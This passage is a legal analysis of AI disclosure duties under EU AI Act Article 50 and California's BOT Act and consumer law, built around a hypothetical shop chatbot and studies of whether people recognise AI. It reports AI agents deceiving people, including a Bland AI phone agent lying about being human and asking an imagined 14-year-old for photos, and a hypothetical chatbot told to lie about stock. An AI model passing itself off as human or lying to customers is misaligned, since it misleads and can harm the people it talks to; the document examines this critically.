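Under Article 50(5), people must receive the information in a clear and distinguishable manner, at the latest when they first interact with the system. The European Commission takes "clear" to mean that people can notice and understand the information, and "distinguishable" to mean that they can easily tell it apart from everything around it. "First interaction" refers to each person's first contact, so informing one customer doesn't meet the requirement for the next. The notice should appear at least once at the start of each session.

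Providers may choose the form of the notice, but they must tell people explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial. Several common kinds of small print do not meet this standard.

| Notice | Enough by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A banner at the chat window reading "You are interacting with an AI system" | Usually | It is explicit and people see it where they type |
| A greeting in which the chatbot identifies itself as AI | Usually | It comes with the first message |
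| A spoken statement at the start of a call | Usually | The caller hears it before the conversation begins |
| A distinctive tone on a call | No | It can only support a spoken statement |
| The word "assistant" | No | It could describe a person |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No | It does not identify the chat as one of those services |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No | It names a technology without explaining what that means for the user |
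| A clause in the terms and conditions | No | Users often do not read them |
| An invisible watermark | No | People cannot perceive it |

The BOT Act leaves open whether "virtual assistant" is a clear disclosure, so a Californian shop can still argue that it is. These examples show that a European provider that relies on the word "assistant" alone goes against the guidelines.

If children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to interact with a system, the provider has to adapt the notice to them. A notice for children has to be simple enough for them to understand. The notice also has to meet the accessibility requirements that other EU laws already impose on the product, such as the rules for public-sector websites, but Article 50 adds no new technical requirements for accessibility. The European Commission also warns against using too many notices, because people stop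 noticing banners that appear everywhere.

One prominent notice is likely to be enough in most cases. The European Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as those where users may become emotionally attached to the system or where it gives financial, legal or health advice. It also expects the system to disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. Article 50(1) gives some support for reminders because it requires the system's design to keep people informed. A provider could object that Article 50(5) mentions only the first interaction, but that provision sets the latest time for the initial notice and is separate from the design requirement. The number of reminders required is harder to derive from the text.

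Consumer law can require a provider to mention AI in its sales material even when the obviousness exception applies. If someone pays for a chatbot subscription or a virtual coaching service, the fact that AI provides it may be an essential characteristic of the service, in which case the seller has to disclose it before the consumer is bound by the contract.

### Deep fakes and a different audience

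Article 50(4) contains a separate rule for deep fakes, which comes closer than Article 50(1) to a pure impression-based standard. Article 3(60) defines a deep fake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles something real, such as a person, animal, product, place or event, and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The deployer, who uses the AI system to make the content, must label it.

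Whether content creates this false appearance is an objective question, and the European Commission says that the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. DIHK and *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the American law firm Jones Walker, both point this out to companies. A firm that makes a realistic AI video of its chief executive congratulating the staff has made a deep fake, even if it only wanted to save her time.

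The European Commission also tells deployers to consider the actual mix of people likely to see the content, rather than an average person. It accepts that a false appearance to children, elderly people or people who know little about AI may be enough. Suppose the furniture shop posts an AI video in which a famous designer praises its desks. If many older viewers believe the video is real, it can be a deep fake even if most viewers don't. The Act's wording supports applying a different standard from the one in Article 50(1), because Article 3(60) refers simply to "a person" while Article 50(1) describes someone reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

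However, a deployer need not consider every possible viewer, such as people who see a video only because someone copied it from a subscribers' page. Viewers' expectations also matter. Cinema audiences know that films use special effects, so an AI-generated prairie behind real actors does not normally make a film a deep fake. An advertisement in which mice argue about cheese is not a deep fake either, because nobody would take it for a recording of real events.

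The two rules may also treat doubt differently. A viewer who cannot decide whether a video is genuine has not clearly formed a false impression, so the definition of a deep fake may not apply, but a customer who cannot decide whether Anna is a program has a right to be told. The rules differ less in practice than on paper about whose view counts. If the Commission's strict passage about vulnerable users is right, a minority of them can determine whether disclosure is required under Article 50(1) as well.

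### Intent and the size of the fine

Intent matters again when an authority sets the penalty for a breach. The European Commission lists the "negligent or intentional character" of the infringement as a relevant factor, along with its gravity, duration and consequences and the company's cooperation. Suppose one provider forgets the notice and another removes it after a test shows that customers buy more desks without it. Both have breached Article 50(1), but the second can expect a larger fine. In California, internal messages and test results could decide whether a shop is liable, but under the AI Act they affect only the size of the fine.

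The maximum fine for large companies is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks at most €120,000.

An authority can act on its own initiative or on a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including a consumer group that has never used the chatbot. A private plaintiff under California's UCL, by contrast, must have lost money or property. But a complaint under the AI Act is only a request for an authority to investigate, and the Act does not give the complainant damages.

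### Dates, guidelines and enforcement so far

The start date of 2 August 2026 applied to every system under Article 50(1), however long it had been on the market. The only grace period, which ran until 2 December 2026, was for the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content under Article 50(2), and only for systems already on the market before August. If Anna also generated pictures of desks in customers' living rooms, its provider could wait until December to mark the pictures but had to show the notice in the chat from August.

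The European Commission's *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) invited comments from 8 May to 3 June. Jones Walker report that the Commission published the final guidelines in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, so it has now completed the formal adoption it postponed in July. The passages the firm quotes from the published version match the July text. The Commission intends to revise the guidelines as authorities and courts gain experience.

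No regulator appears to have taken public enforcement action under Article 50(1) yet. The Commission's AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company provides both the chatbot and the general-purpose model behind it. The Office sent its first formal information requests under the AI Act on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, they went to providers of general-purpose models and concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, rather than chatbot notices.

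Jones Walker objects that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to apply a label, so the duty binds those who intend to comply. This is a fair criticism of relying on notices to stop fraud, but it has less force against Article 50(1) as a rule for ordinary businesses, which may confuse customers unintentionally and will usually add a notice once the law requires one. The provider also has to build the notice in, so a fraudster using a commercial chatbot would have to remove or hide it.

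National authorities supervise most chatbots, and some countries have been slow to prepare. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In Sweden, the telecoms regulator, PTS, checks compliance with the labelling rules, but its mandate ends on 31 December 2026. PTS then becomes part of a new digital agency, whose instructions do not mention supervision under the AI Act, according to Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026).

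## A shop chatbot that customers take for an employee

A furniture shop may let customers think that Anna is an employee because it sells more desks that way. The best-known evidence for this is a field experiment that predates today's fluent chatbots, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company in Asia to six groups, all of which received sales calls by telephone. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and a chatbot called the other four. The chatbot either did not disclose that it was a chatbot or did so at an earlier or later stage.

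Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and was four times more effective than inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that it was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%. For example, if it had sold to 50 out of 1,000 customers without disclosure, it would have sold to about ten with disclosure. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

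The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when disclosure came late. A shop in the EU cannot disclose late, since Article 50 requires the information no later than the first interaction. The calls were also unsolicited, whereas Anna's customers open the chat themselves to ask about a desk.

### What disclosure costs a seller now

Later experiments mostly found smaller losses. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) tested a voice chatbot with 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosure reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%, and the loss was smaller when the chatbot used interjections and filler words as a person would.

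Text chat is closer to Anna's case. *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 160 people ordered a pizza from an invented delivery service through a working chatbot. The chatbot introduced itself as a chatbot to about half of them. Their trust in the firm averaged 4.81 on a seven-point scale, against 5.26 among the others. Stated willingness to buy was almost the same in both groups (5.06 against 5.17), although a further analysis suggested that lower trust reduced it slightly.

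In an experiment with 231 new participants, disclosure lowered trust when the chatbot's style was plain, but not when it used emojis, animated pictures and the customer's name. De Cicco and colleagues then compared a notice before the chat with an introduction inside it. The notice made hardly any difference, but the introduction lowered willingness to buy from 5.32 to 3.94. The European Commission's guidelines normally accept either form, so on these figures a shop could put a banner above the chat window with little effect on willingness to buy. The participants in the first two experiments were about 22 years old on average, and nearly all of them knew that the delivery service did not exist.

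The most recent experiment suggests a label may change little because people already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a persuasive chatbot in late July 2026. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent one. Afterwards, 98 to 99% of participants in every group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

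A notice that also revealed the chatbot's instructions and its aim to persuade cut the effect to 6.3 points. Shoppers would probably learn less from such a notice, because they already know that a shop wants to sell them something. The experiment involved no purchases, and people taking an online survey have little reason to expect a live person, less than visitors to a shop's website have.

The truck and pizza papers appear to have been published in 2022, so much of their data probably predates ChatGPT. It is therefore uncertain how much a notice hurts a shop today, and the effect may be shrinking as customers get used to chatbots. A manager who remembers the 80% figure may still hide that Anna is a chatbot, and an intent-based law can cover him even if hiding it no longer brings any gain.

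### A liar, a truthful seller and a shop that never thought about it

Suppose three shops use Anna without telling customers that it is a bot. The first hides this to raise sales and lies about its stock. The second hides it for the same reason but says only true things about its desks. The third uses the name and photograph that came with the software and never thought about them.

| Shop | Shop's position under the BOT Act | Chatbot vendor's position under Article 50(1) |
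|---|---|---|
| Hides the bot and lies about stock | Violation, if the disguise serves the lie | Breach |
| Hides the bot but says only true things | Violation only if "content" includes identity | Breach |
| Never thought about the name | No violation | Breach |

The lying shop has instructed Anna to tell hesitant customers "I've just looked in the storeroom and we only have two left" when there are forty. This is close to the main kind of conduct the BOT Act targets, because the manager wants customers to take Anna for an employee and uses that belief to make a false statement credible in order to sell desks. A defence lawyer would dispute that the lie depended on the disguise, especially if the product page showed the same false number.

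At the truthful shop, the chatbot says two desks are left, and that is true. Whether the shop violated the BOT Act therefore depends on whether "the content of the communication" includes the speaker's identity. On the narrow reading it does not, so the shop is not liable even if the manager admits in writing that he wanted customers to take the chatbot for an employee.

The inattentive shop does not violate the BOT Act, because it has no intent to mislead. It could still face an expensive lawsuit. Anscombe and colleagues warn that courts often hesitate to dismiss claims about deception and intent early, so even a retailer with strong arguments may have to litigate for a long time. They also suggest that a retailer could describe its bot as providing customer service rather than encouraging sales. That description would fit a bot that reports where a parcel is better than it fits Anna, which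 advises people who are choosing a desk.

The chatbot's vendor may have intended to mislead customers even though the shop did not. It might have chosen the name and photograph because its own tests showed that customers buy more when they take the chatbot for a person. The BOT Act applies to whoever uses the bot, and a prosecutor could argue that a vendor that runs Anna on its own servers and earns a commission on each desk also uses it. If a court rejected that argument, neither company would have violated the law, because the shop would be the bot's only user and it had no intent to mislead.

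Article 50(1) leads to the same result in all three cases, because Anna gave no notice and a shop's chatbot is unlikely to qualify for the obviousness exception. The number of desks in the storeroom matters only under other laws.

### When the shop removes the vendor's notice

Article 50(1) also leaves a gap, because it places the duty on the vendor even when the shop causes the harm. Suppose the vendor supplies Anna with a banner reading "You are interacting with an AI system", and the shop deletes it to sell more desks. Article 50 requires deployers such as the shop to inform people about emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes and some published texts, but not to show a notice in a chat. The shop may have deliberately misled its customers without breaching Article 50.

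Whether the vendor is in breach probably depends on how the notice disappeared. The European Commission holds providers responsible for informing people throughout the system's lifecycle, but only for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". If the vendor's settings include a switch that turns the notice off, the version without a notice is part of what the vendor put on the market. The vendor would then struggle to argue that it designed Anna to inform people. The vendor has a much better defence if the shop's web developer hid the notice with a few lines of code, against the contract.

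The vendor can reduce this risk by also putting the disclosure in Anna's first message, where the shop can't easily remove it. It can also forbid removal in the contract and stop serving shops that remove the disclosure anyway. These steps protect the customer only if the vendor keeps checking what its shops are doing, and Article 50 does not say how closely the vendor must check.

### When the shop becomes the provider

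The shop owes the duty itself if it is Anna's provider. The European Commission gives the example of a provider that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name for its own use. A shop that builds its own chat software around another company's language model would probably also be a provider, because the customer talks to the finished chatbot, not to the bare model.

A shop also becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies one that another company has put on the market, for instance with new training data, and puts the modified system into service under its own name. The original provider is still responsible for the original system.

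The shop's position is less clear if it changes only the chatbot's name. The law firm Reed Smith advises businesses to consider whether rebranding or "white-labelling" (selling or using another company's product under one's own brand) could make them providers. Article 25 of the AI Act expressly makes them providers if the system is high-risk, such as one that helps employers choose between job applicants, but the Act has no such rule for an ordinary shop chatbot. A new name alone probably doesn't make the shop a provider. A regulator could cite the general definition of a provider, which covers anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name, but a shop that buys a finished product hasn't had it developed.

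Deleting the banner is a kind of modification, and it removes the one feature that Article 50(1) requires. However, it doesn't change Anna's replies, whereas new training data changes how a system behaves. A regulator would have the best chance of treating the shop as a provider if the shop had both renamed Anna and removed the banner. Until a court accepts that argument, consumer law is a more reliable basis for action against the shop.

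### General rules that need no intent

Plaintiffs can sue under California's UCL over unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and Anscombe and colleagues expected in 2018 that they would try both claims against bots. A claim of unlawful practices requires a BOT Act violation, including the intent specified in the Act, but a claim of fraudulent practices can succeed without one if the practice is likely to deceive. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a case about painkiller advertisements, a California appeal court held that the practice must be likely to deceive ordinary consumers acting reasonably, not just a few careless ones.

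The inattentive shop can therefore lose under the UCL. A chatbot with a woman's name and photograph and fluent replies may well lead a significant share of reasonable customers to think that an employee is answering. The shop could offer a survey showing that its customers recognise Anna as software, as nearly all the participants in the British experiment did with their chatbot. That would be a strong defence in California, where the plaintiff has to show that deception is likely. It would help a European vendor less, because the vendor has to show that the average person has almost no doubt.

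A chatbot with no name or photograph is harder to challenge under the UCL, because the shop has only kept silent. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a case about engine defects, a California appeal court allowed claims over a company's silence only where the omitted fact contradicted something the company had said or the company had a duty to disclose it. The BOT Act makes disclosure a defence and does not clearly create such a duty.

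The shop might also object that the Legislature considered undisclosed bots in 2018 and prohibited only deliberate deception. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another law blocks a UCL claim if it actually permits the conduct, but that a law does not permit conduct merely by failing to prohibit it. The BOT Act also expressly preserves duties under other laws.

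The EU's counterpart, the UCPD, applies to traders, so it covers the shop even when the shop did not build Anna. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a Hungarian cable company gave a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading practice, even though the error was unintentional and affected only one customer.

An authority could argue that Anna's name and photograph create a misleading overall impression, or that the shop omitted material information, which Article 7 of the UCPD prohibits. Reed Smith considers that a missing AI disclosure could be such an omission. Article 7(5) strengthens the argument because it treats information that EU law requires in commercial communications as material. The shop could reply that the chatbot notice requirement is not specific to commerce and that the vendor must provide the notice. The lie about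 stock is a simpler case because Article 6 lists a product's availability among the facts that a trader may not misrepresent.

### Materiality and loss

California's intent requirement therefore matters less for sales than it appears to from the BOT Act alone. If Anna is convincing, a prosecutor can use the UCL's likely-to-deceive test for fraudulent practices without proving what the manager intended. Intent still matters for failed attempts, which the BOT Act covers but the UCL test fits poorly.

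Without the BOT Act, the case would probably depend on materiality, meaning whether the false impression would matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to buy. Sales figures can help to prove this. If a notice reduces purchases by four-fifths, as Luo and colleagues found, many buyers evidently cared who was selling, but if sales stay the same, the shop can argue that its silence made no difference. A manager who argues that labelling Anna would ruin the business is therefore giving the other side its best evidence of materiality.

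Under the UCPD, a practice can influence a transactional decision without changing what the customer buys. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), which concerned an Italian supermarket's promotion of a laptop that shoppers could not find in the store, the Court of Justice held that even the decision to enter a shop counts as a transactional decision. By analogy, an authority could argue that Anna influenced such a decision if a typical customer would have telephoned the showroom instead of continuing the chat, even if that customer would still have bought the same oak desk.

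A private plaintiff in California can sometimes meet the UCL's requirement of lost money or property even if the product is sound. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let buyers sue over working locks with a false "Made in U.S.A." label because they alleged that they would not have bought the locks without it. A customer who would not have bought a desk if she had known she was dealing with a chatbot could make the same argument. Recovering money is harder, because the court has to put a value on what she lost, and the desk may be worth what she paid.

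### What 10,000 undisclosed chats could cost

Suppose Anna chats with 10,000 people in California and shows none of them a notice. If a court imposes the full $2,500 for each person, the UCL penalties come to $25 million. The maximum is the same whether the plaintiff proves a BOT Act violation or only that customers were likely to be deceived, so the manager's intent does not change it.

The same conduct could also violate California's false advertising law, which would raise the theoretical total to $50 million. That law covers statements that the seller knew were misleading or would have known were misleading with reasonable care, so the inattentive shop could be liable for carelessness.

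Actual penalties are usually much lower, because courts must consider how serious, persistent and wilful the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. Even so, in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of surgical mesh, a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation. If a court thought $10 per chat was enough for an honest mistake, the furniture shop would pay $100,000.

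The AI Act's maximum fine depends on the size of the company that committed the breach, which for Article 50(1) is the provider. The figures below assume that the small vendor qualifies as a small or medium-sized company and the large vendor does not.

| Who pays | Law | Theoretical maximum | Maximum divided by 10,000 chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in California | UCL alone | $25 million | $2,500 |
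| Small vendor, turnover €10 million | AI Act | €300,000 | €30 |
| Large vendor, turnover €200 million | AI Act | €15 million | €1,500 |
| Shop that only deploys Anna | AI Act, Article 50(1) | None | None |

The California maximum rises with every chat, while the European one does not. After 1,000 chats, the shop could face up to $2.5 million in California, and the large vendor's maximum in the EU would still be €15 million. If a dollar and a euro were worth the same, the two maximums would be equal at 6,000 chats. Supplying Anna to 500 shops would not raise the vendor's maximum either, although the number of people affected can raise the actual fine, up to that maximum.

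A European shop that removed the notice can still be fined under consumer law. When national authorities act together against a cross-border infringement, EU law requires member states to set a maximum fine of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. For a shop with a turnover of €10 million in those countries, the maximum must be at least €400,000, which is more than the AI Act allows against a small vendor with the same turnover.

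## A phone agent that sounds human

If the furniture shop has Anna answer its phone, there is no chat window to hold a disclosure banner. The shop may also have stronger reasons for not disclosing that Anna is a bot, since the largest recorded drop in purchases from disclosure, about 80%, came from telephone sales calls. But the BOT Act may not apply to Anna's false statements on the phone, even though it could cover the same statements in the chat window.

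### Duplex and Bland AI

At Google's developer conference in May 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex, software that makes bookings by telephone. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) describes calls to a hair salon and a restaurant. The voice hesitated and said "um" as a person would. According to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, the receptionist did not know she was speaking with software, and critics objected to this most.

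Google soon promised a version "with disclosure built-in", in a statement that NDTV published. It would not tell reporters what people would hear, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*. By late June, Duplex introduced itself as "Google's automated booking service" and the caller ID read "Google Assistant", SiliconANGLE (2018) reported. In the 11 states that required it, the voice would also say that it was recording the call. Google kept the hesitations, so the voice still sounded human after it had identified itself.

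Six years later, *Wired* tested a telephone agent from Bland AI, a San Francisco company that sells automated sales and customer support calls to businesses. NDTV, summarising the article, reports that a customer could program the agent to make people believe they were speaking with a real person, and that it also lied without being told to. GZERO Media (2024) describes a role-play in which the agent took notes for a doctor's office. It lied about being human and followed instructions to ask an imaginary 14-year-old patient for photographs and upload them to a shared server.

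Google controlled what Duplex said at the start of every call. Bland AI sells a tool that other companies configure, so whether people learn they are talking to software can depend on many separate businesses. VentureBeat reports that Bland AI wants its agents to work alongside those companies' employees.

By 2026 a business could also build an agent from commercially available parts. For a research project, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, combined language models, synthetic voices and animated faces in 143 ways, using commercial services for the voices and faces. Voice agents still don't always disclose that they are AI. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) reports that a voice assistant called "Daniel" phoned a Brisbane radio host about selling property. It didn't say at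 first that it was an AI, and she took several minutes to realise. Asking doesn't always work either. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested in 42,000 voice interactions whether AI models reveal what they are when asked, and concluded that making them do so reliably remains a technical challenge.

### Whether a telephone call is "online"

The BOT Act applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate or interact with another person "online", which California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A restaurant's telephone does not fit that definition. A law-firm note on LexBlog, written before the law took effect, also stresses that the law applies only to online communications.

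A prosecutor could reply that a diner starts a Duplex call from a digital application, Google Assistant, and that many telephone calls now travel over the internet. But the receptionist doesn't encounter the bot in the application. If sending a voice over the internet were enough, the Legislature would have had little reason to list websites and applications. The March 2018 bill contained rules for spoken notices, so its drafters had thought about sound, though a voice can also come from a website. The Legislature rewrote the bill three times after the Duplex demonstration, and the final definition still does not mention telephone calls.

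The better reading is therefore that an ordinary telephone call is not online. Oddly, this means that a customer who presses a microphone button on the furniture shop's website and speaks to Anna is having an online conversation, but one who dials the number below the button probably isn't, even though the same software gives the same answers in the same voice.

The definition of a bot is also hard to apply here, because it requires an "automated online account" and a telephone number is not an account in the ordinary sense. The shop may set up the calls through an account with Anna's vendor, but customers never encounter that account. Human staff may also handle some of the calls. When someone who answered a Duplex test call in 2018 objected to the recording, a human operator called back and finished the booking. A service that hands many of its calls to employees might not meet the requirement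 that "all or substantially all" of the account's actions come from software.

AB 410, which stalled in 2025, would have removed only some of these doubts. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), a bot could be an "automated online account or application", so a voice agent would no longer have needed an account to count as a bot. The bill kept the old definition of "online" but didn't repeat the word in its new duty to disclose. A court would have had to decide whether "online" in the definition of a bot applied to "application" as well as "account".

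### A machine that acts for the buyer

If a court did treat telephone calls as online, Duplex would still raise the question of whether the BOT Act covers bots that act for the customer rather than, like Anna, for the shop. The Act requires an aim to "incentivize a purchase or sale of goods or services in a commercial transaction". This wording is not limited to sellers' bots, and a caller who gets a salon to accept an appointment has helped to bring about a sale.

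"Incentivize" is the weaker point, because it suggests giving someone a reason to act. A salon already wants customers, so a caller who asks for an appointment is only accepting its offer. A restaurant booking fits even less well, because the diner hasn't bought anything yet and may never turn up. Haggling would be different, because a buyer's agent that calls the furniture shop and invents a rival's lower price to get a discount on the oak desk gives the shop a false reason to sell.

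The ordinary booking also involves no deception about content, unless "content" includes who is speaking, because Duplex gave a real time for a real customer. Its hesitations are ambiguous evidence of intent, just as a chatbot's typing pauses are. The diner who asked for the booking may also count as a person who "uses" the bot, and may never have thought about how it sounded.

None of these doubts would help the shop that hides its bot and lies about stock. But if its agent tells the same lies by telephone, the shop does not violate the BOT Act under the better reading of "online".

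The same gap affects elections. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recount in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that in January 2024 an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had commissioned the recording, which was made with commercial voice-cloning software. If the calls had gone to Californians before a California election, a prosecutor would have had strong evidence of intent, of deception about content and of an aim to influence a vote, but the calls would have come by telephone and the BOT Act covers bots that communicate online.

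| Contact with a person in California | Online? | Intent, content and purpose | Likely result under the BOT Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplex telephones a salon to book a haircut | Probably not | Doubtful | No violation |
| Anna telephones a customer, claims to be an employee and lies about stock | Probably not | Present | No violation |
| A cloned voice telephones voters to keep them from voting | Probably not | Present | No violation |
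| Anna tells the same lies by voice on the shop's website | Yes | Present | Violation, if Anna counts as an "account" |

### Rules on artificial voices

Federal law fills part of this gap. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts artificial or prerecorded voice calls to mobile and home telephones, mainly by requiring the consent of the person called. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under it. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or for up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. However, trial courts need not follow the FCC's ruling under the US Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025).

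The statute restricts calls made without consent, whether or not the voice fools anyone. If a customer has agreed to automated calls, a call from Anna can be legal even if the customer takes her for an employee. The restrictions on artificial voices generally don't cover calls to business landlines, so Duplex could call a restaurant on one. They also don't apply when the customer calls the shop. The FCC fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using an artificial voice.

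California has a separate rule for machines that dial numbers and play recorded messages. A live human voice must first introduce the message and, since 2025, say if the message uses an AI-generated voice. This rule would suit a recorded advertisement for desks better than an agent that composes its replies during the call. For a conversation, the UCL's likely-to-deceive test is more useful because it doesn't have the BOT Act's "online" limit.

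### The person who answers in Europe

The duty in Article 50(1) covers telephone calls. The European Commission lists the telephone among the ways people can interact with an AI system, and the receptionist who answers is a natural person even though she is speaking for a business. Duplex acts for the buyer, but that doesn't affect whether the duty applies.

Under the guidelines, AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. Google's opening line of June 2018 would probably have met the duty to disclose the AI, but it named Google and not the diner. That expectation is hard to find in Article 50(1), which mentions only that people are interacting with an AI system. A restaurant has good reason to want the diner's name, but a provider that left it out of the greeting would have a reasonable defence.

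A spoken greeting is easier to miss than a banner, because a receptionist who is busy with another guest cannot replay it. The guidelines recommend reminders in longer calls where appropriate, particularly after an interruption or when the agent changes its role, for example from taking an order to handling a complaint. Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose that it is an AI when the person seems confused, even if nobody has asked. If the receptionist says "You sound tired, long day?", the agent should say that it is an AI rather than just reply that it has been busy.

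Sometimes nobody can predict whether a person will answer. The restaurant may have its own voice agent, in which case there may be no one to inform. The European Commission says that a provider who cannot tell in advance should design the agent to identify itself whenever a person might reasonably be on the line.

A provider could avoid these requirements only if it were obvious that the agent was a machine, and a human-sounding voice makes that less obvious. Anna's vendor could give her a robotic voice, but it has a commercial reason not to, because disclosure did less damage in the experiment with Chinese truck drivers when the chatbot talked more like a person. A vendor may therefore comply with Article 50(1) and still make the rest of the call sound as human as it can.

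### How often people recognise a machine

The European Commission justifies its narrow exception partly by claiming that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system or a human. Experiments support this claim only in some settings.

The best-known support comes from a version of the Turing test, in which a judge questions a human and a machine and has to say which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which 284 students and online workers took turns as judge and as the human being judged. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then said which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. They picked Meta's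 LLaMa-3.1 in 56% of its games with the same instructions.

Without the invented personality, the two models reached only 36% and 38%, although they still had instructions to convince the judge they were human. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules, reached 23%. So a model's success depended heavily on how someone had told it to behave, and some judges mistook even a very crude program for the human.

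A smaller test suggests the result extends beyond English. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges played 36 games in Finnish. Seventeen of their final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, which is about what guessing would produce. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

These results look very different from those of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, whose participants nearly all knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, even without a label. Their chatbot never described itself as an AI unprompted, so participants either worked it out from the setting and the style of the replies or assumed it. But nobody told that chatbot to imitate a person, and participants did not have to choose between it and a real human.

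In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid played recordings averaging about five seconds to 300 listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the recordings were clones made with ElevenLabs, the service used for the false Biden call. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, a little better than guessing. They did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, and telephone conversations are usually unscripted and longer than the clips in the study. The paper also reports that listeners tended to label cloned voices as human.

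The lowest score comes from recordings that imitate scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham et al., 2026), people and AI voices read the same four scripts, including the same "uh"s and pauses. The 22 listeners, who judged 16 clips, were right only 37.5% of the time. Many treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human, which doesn't work when the script includes them. Because the study used so few listeners and only two AI voices, the score may reflect those particular voices more than telephone fraud in general.

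Systems that hold a spoken conversation have done worse than recordings of a single voice. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues collected 2,968 judgments from 397 people who listened to recorded dialogues, most under a minute long. Listeners took the nine AI systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems failed mostly because of how they spoke, and much less because of what they said. Their rhythm was regular, they misplaced stress, and they lacked hesitations and breathing sounds. Google had given Duplex hesitations eight years earlier. The researchers had finished collecting judgments by September 2025, so the results do not cover the newest voice systems.

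Unlike most of these people, the 200 participants in the video-call experiment by Barrington and colleagues did not know that they might be talking to a machine. They joined what looked like an ordinary call, and the agent had instructions to present itself as human. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds that it was an AI, and only 1% said they never had. But the agents were easy to detect. They took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people, and two of the three cues participants mentioned most were the agent's movements and facial expressions, which are absent from a phone call. By asking how long it had taken participants to realise that they were talking to an AI, the researchers also revealed this to anyone who had not noticed.

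### Why recognition is not obviousness

A receptionist who answers forty calls a day is not listening for a machine. The judges in a Turing test are, because the experimenter has told them that one is there, which is part of what a notice would tell the receptionist. So if the judges spot the machine, that doesn't show that its voice would be obvious to the receptionist without a notice. But if they miss it even while listening for it, the receptionist probably would too.

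Even so, a vendor or regulator could not apply the percentages directly to a real call. GPT-4.5 reached 73% by playing an invented character in a game where every judge had to pick which of two partners was human. A shop's agent has to sell desks, and a caller may recognise it as a machine sooner when it recites delivery terms. But human sales assistants recite delivery terms too, so the caller has less to compare it with.

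Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a machine is obvious, which is the test in Article 50(1). A listener may guess correctly and still be unsure, and the European Commission's standard is "almost no doubt". At the rates in the voice-clone results, listeners who heard 100 cloned voices and 100 real ones would call about 61 of the clones artificial, but also about 33 of the real voices. A listener who judges a voice artificial would therefore be right only about 65% of the time, so even when she is right, the machine is hardly obvious to her.

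Undecided people matter for the same reason. During the Finnish games, judges gave 178 running assessments and were undecided in 24% of them. A count of mistakes would leave out these assessments, even though Article 50(1) protects people who are undecided as well as those who are mistaken.

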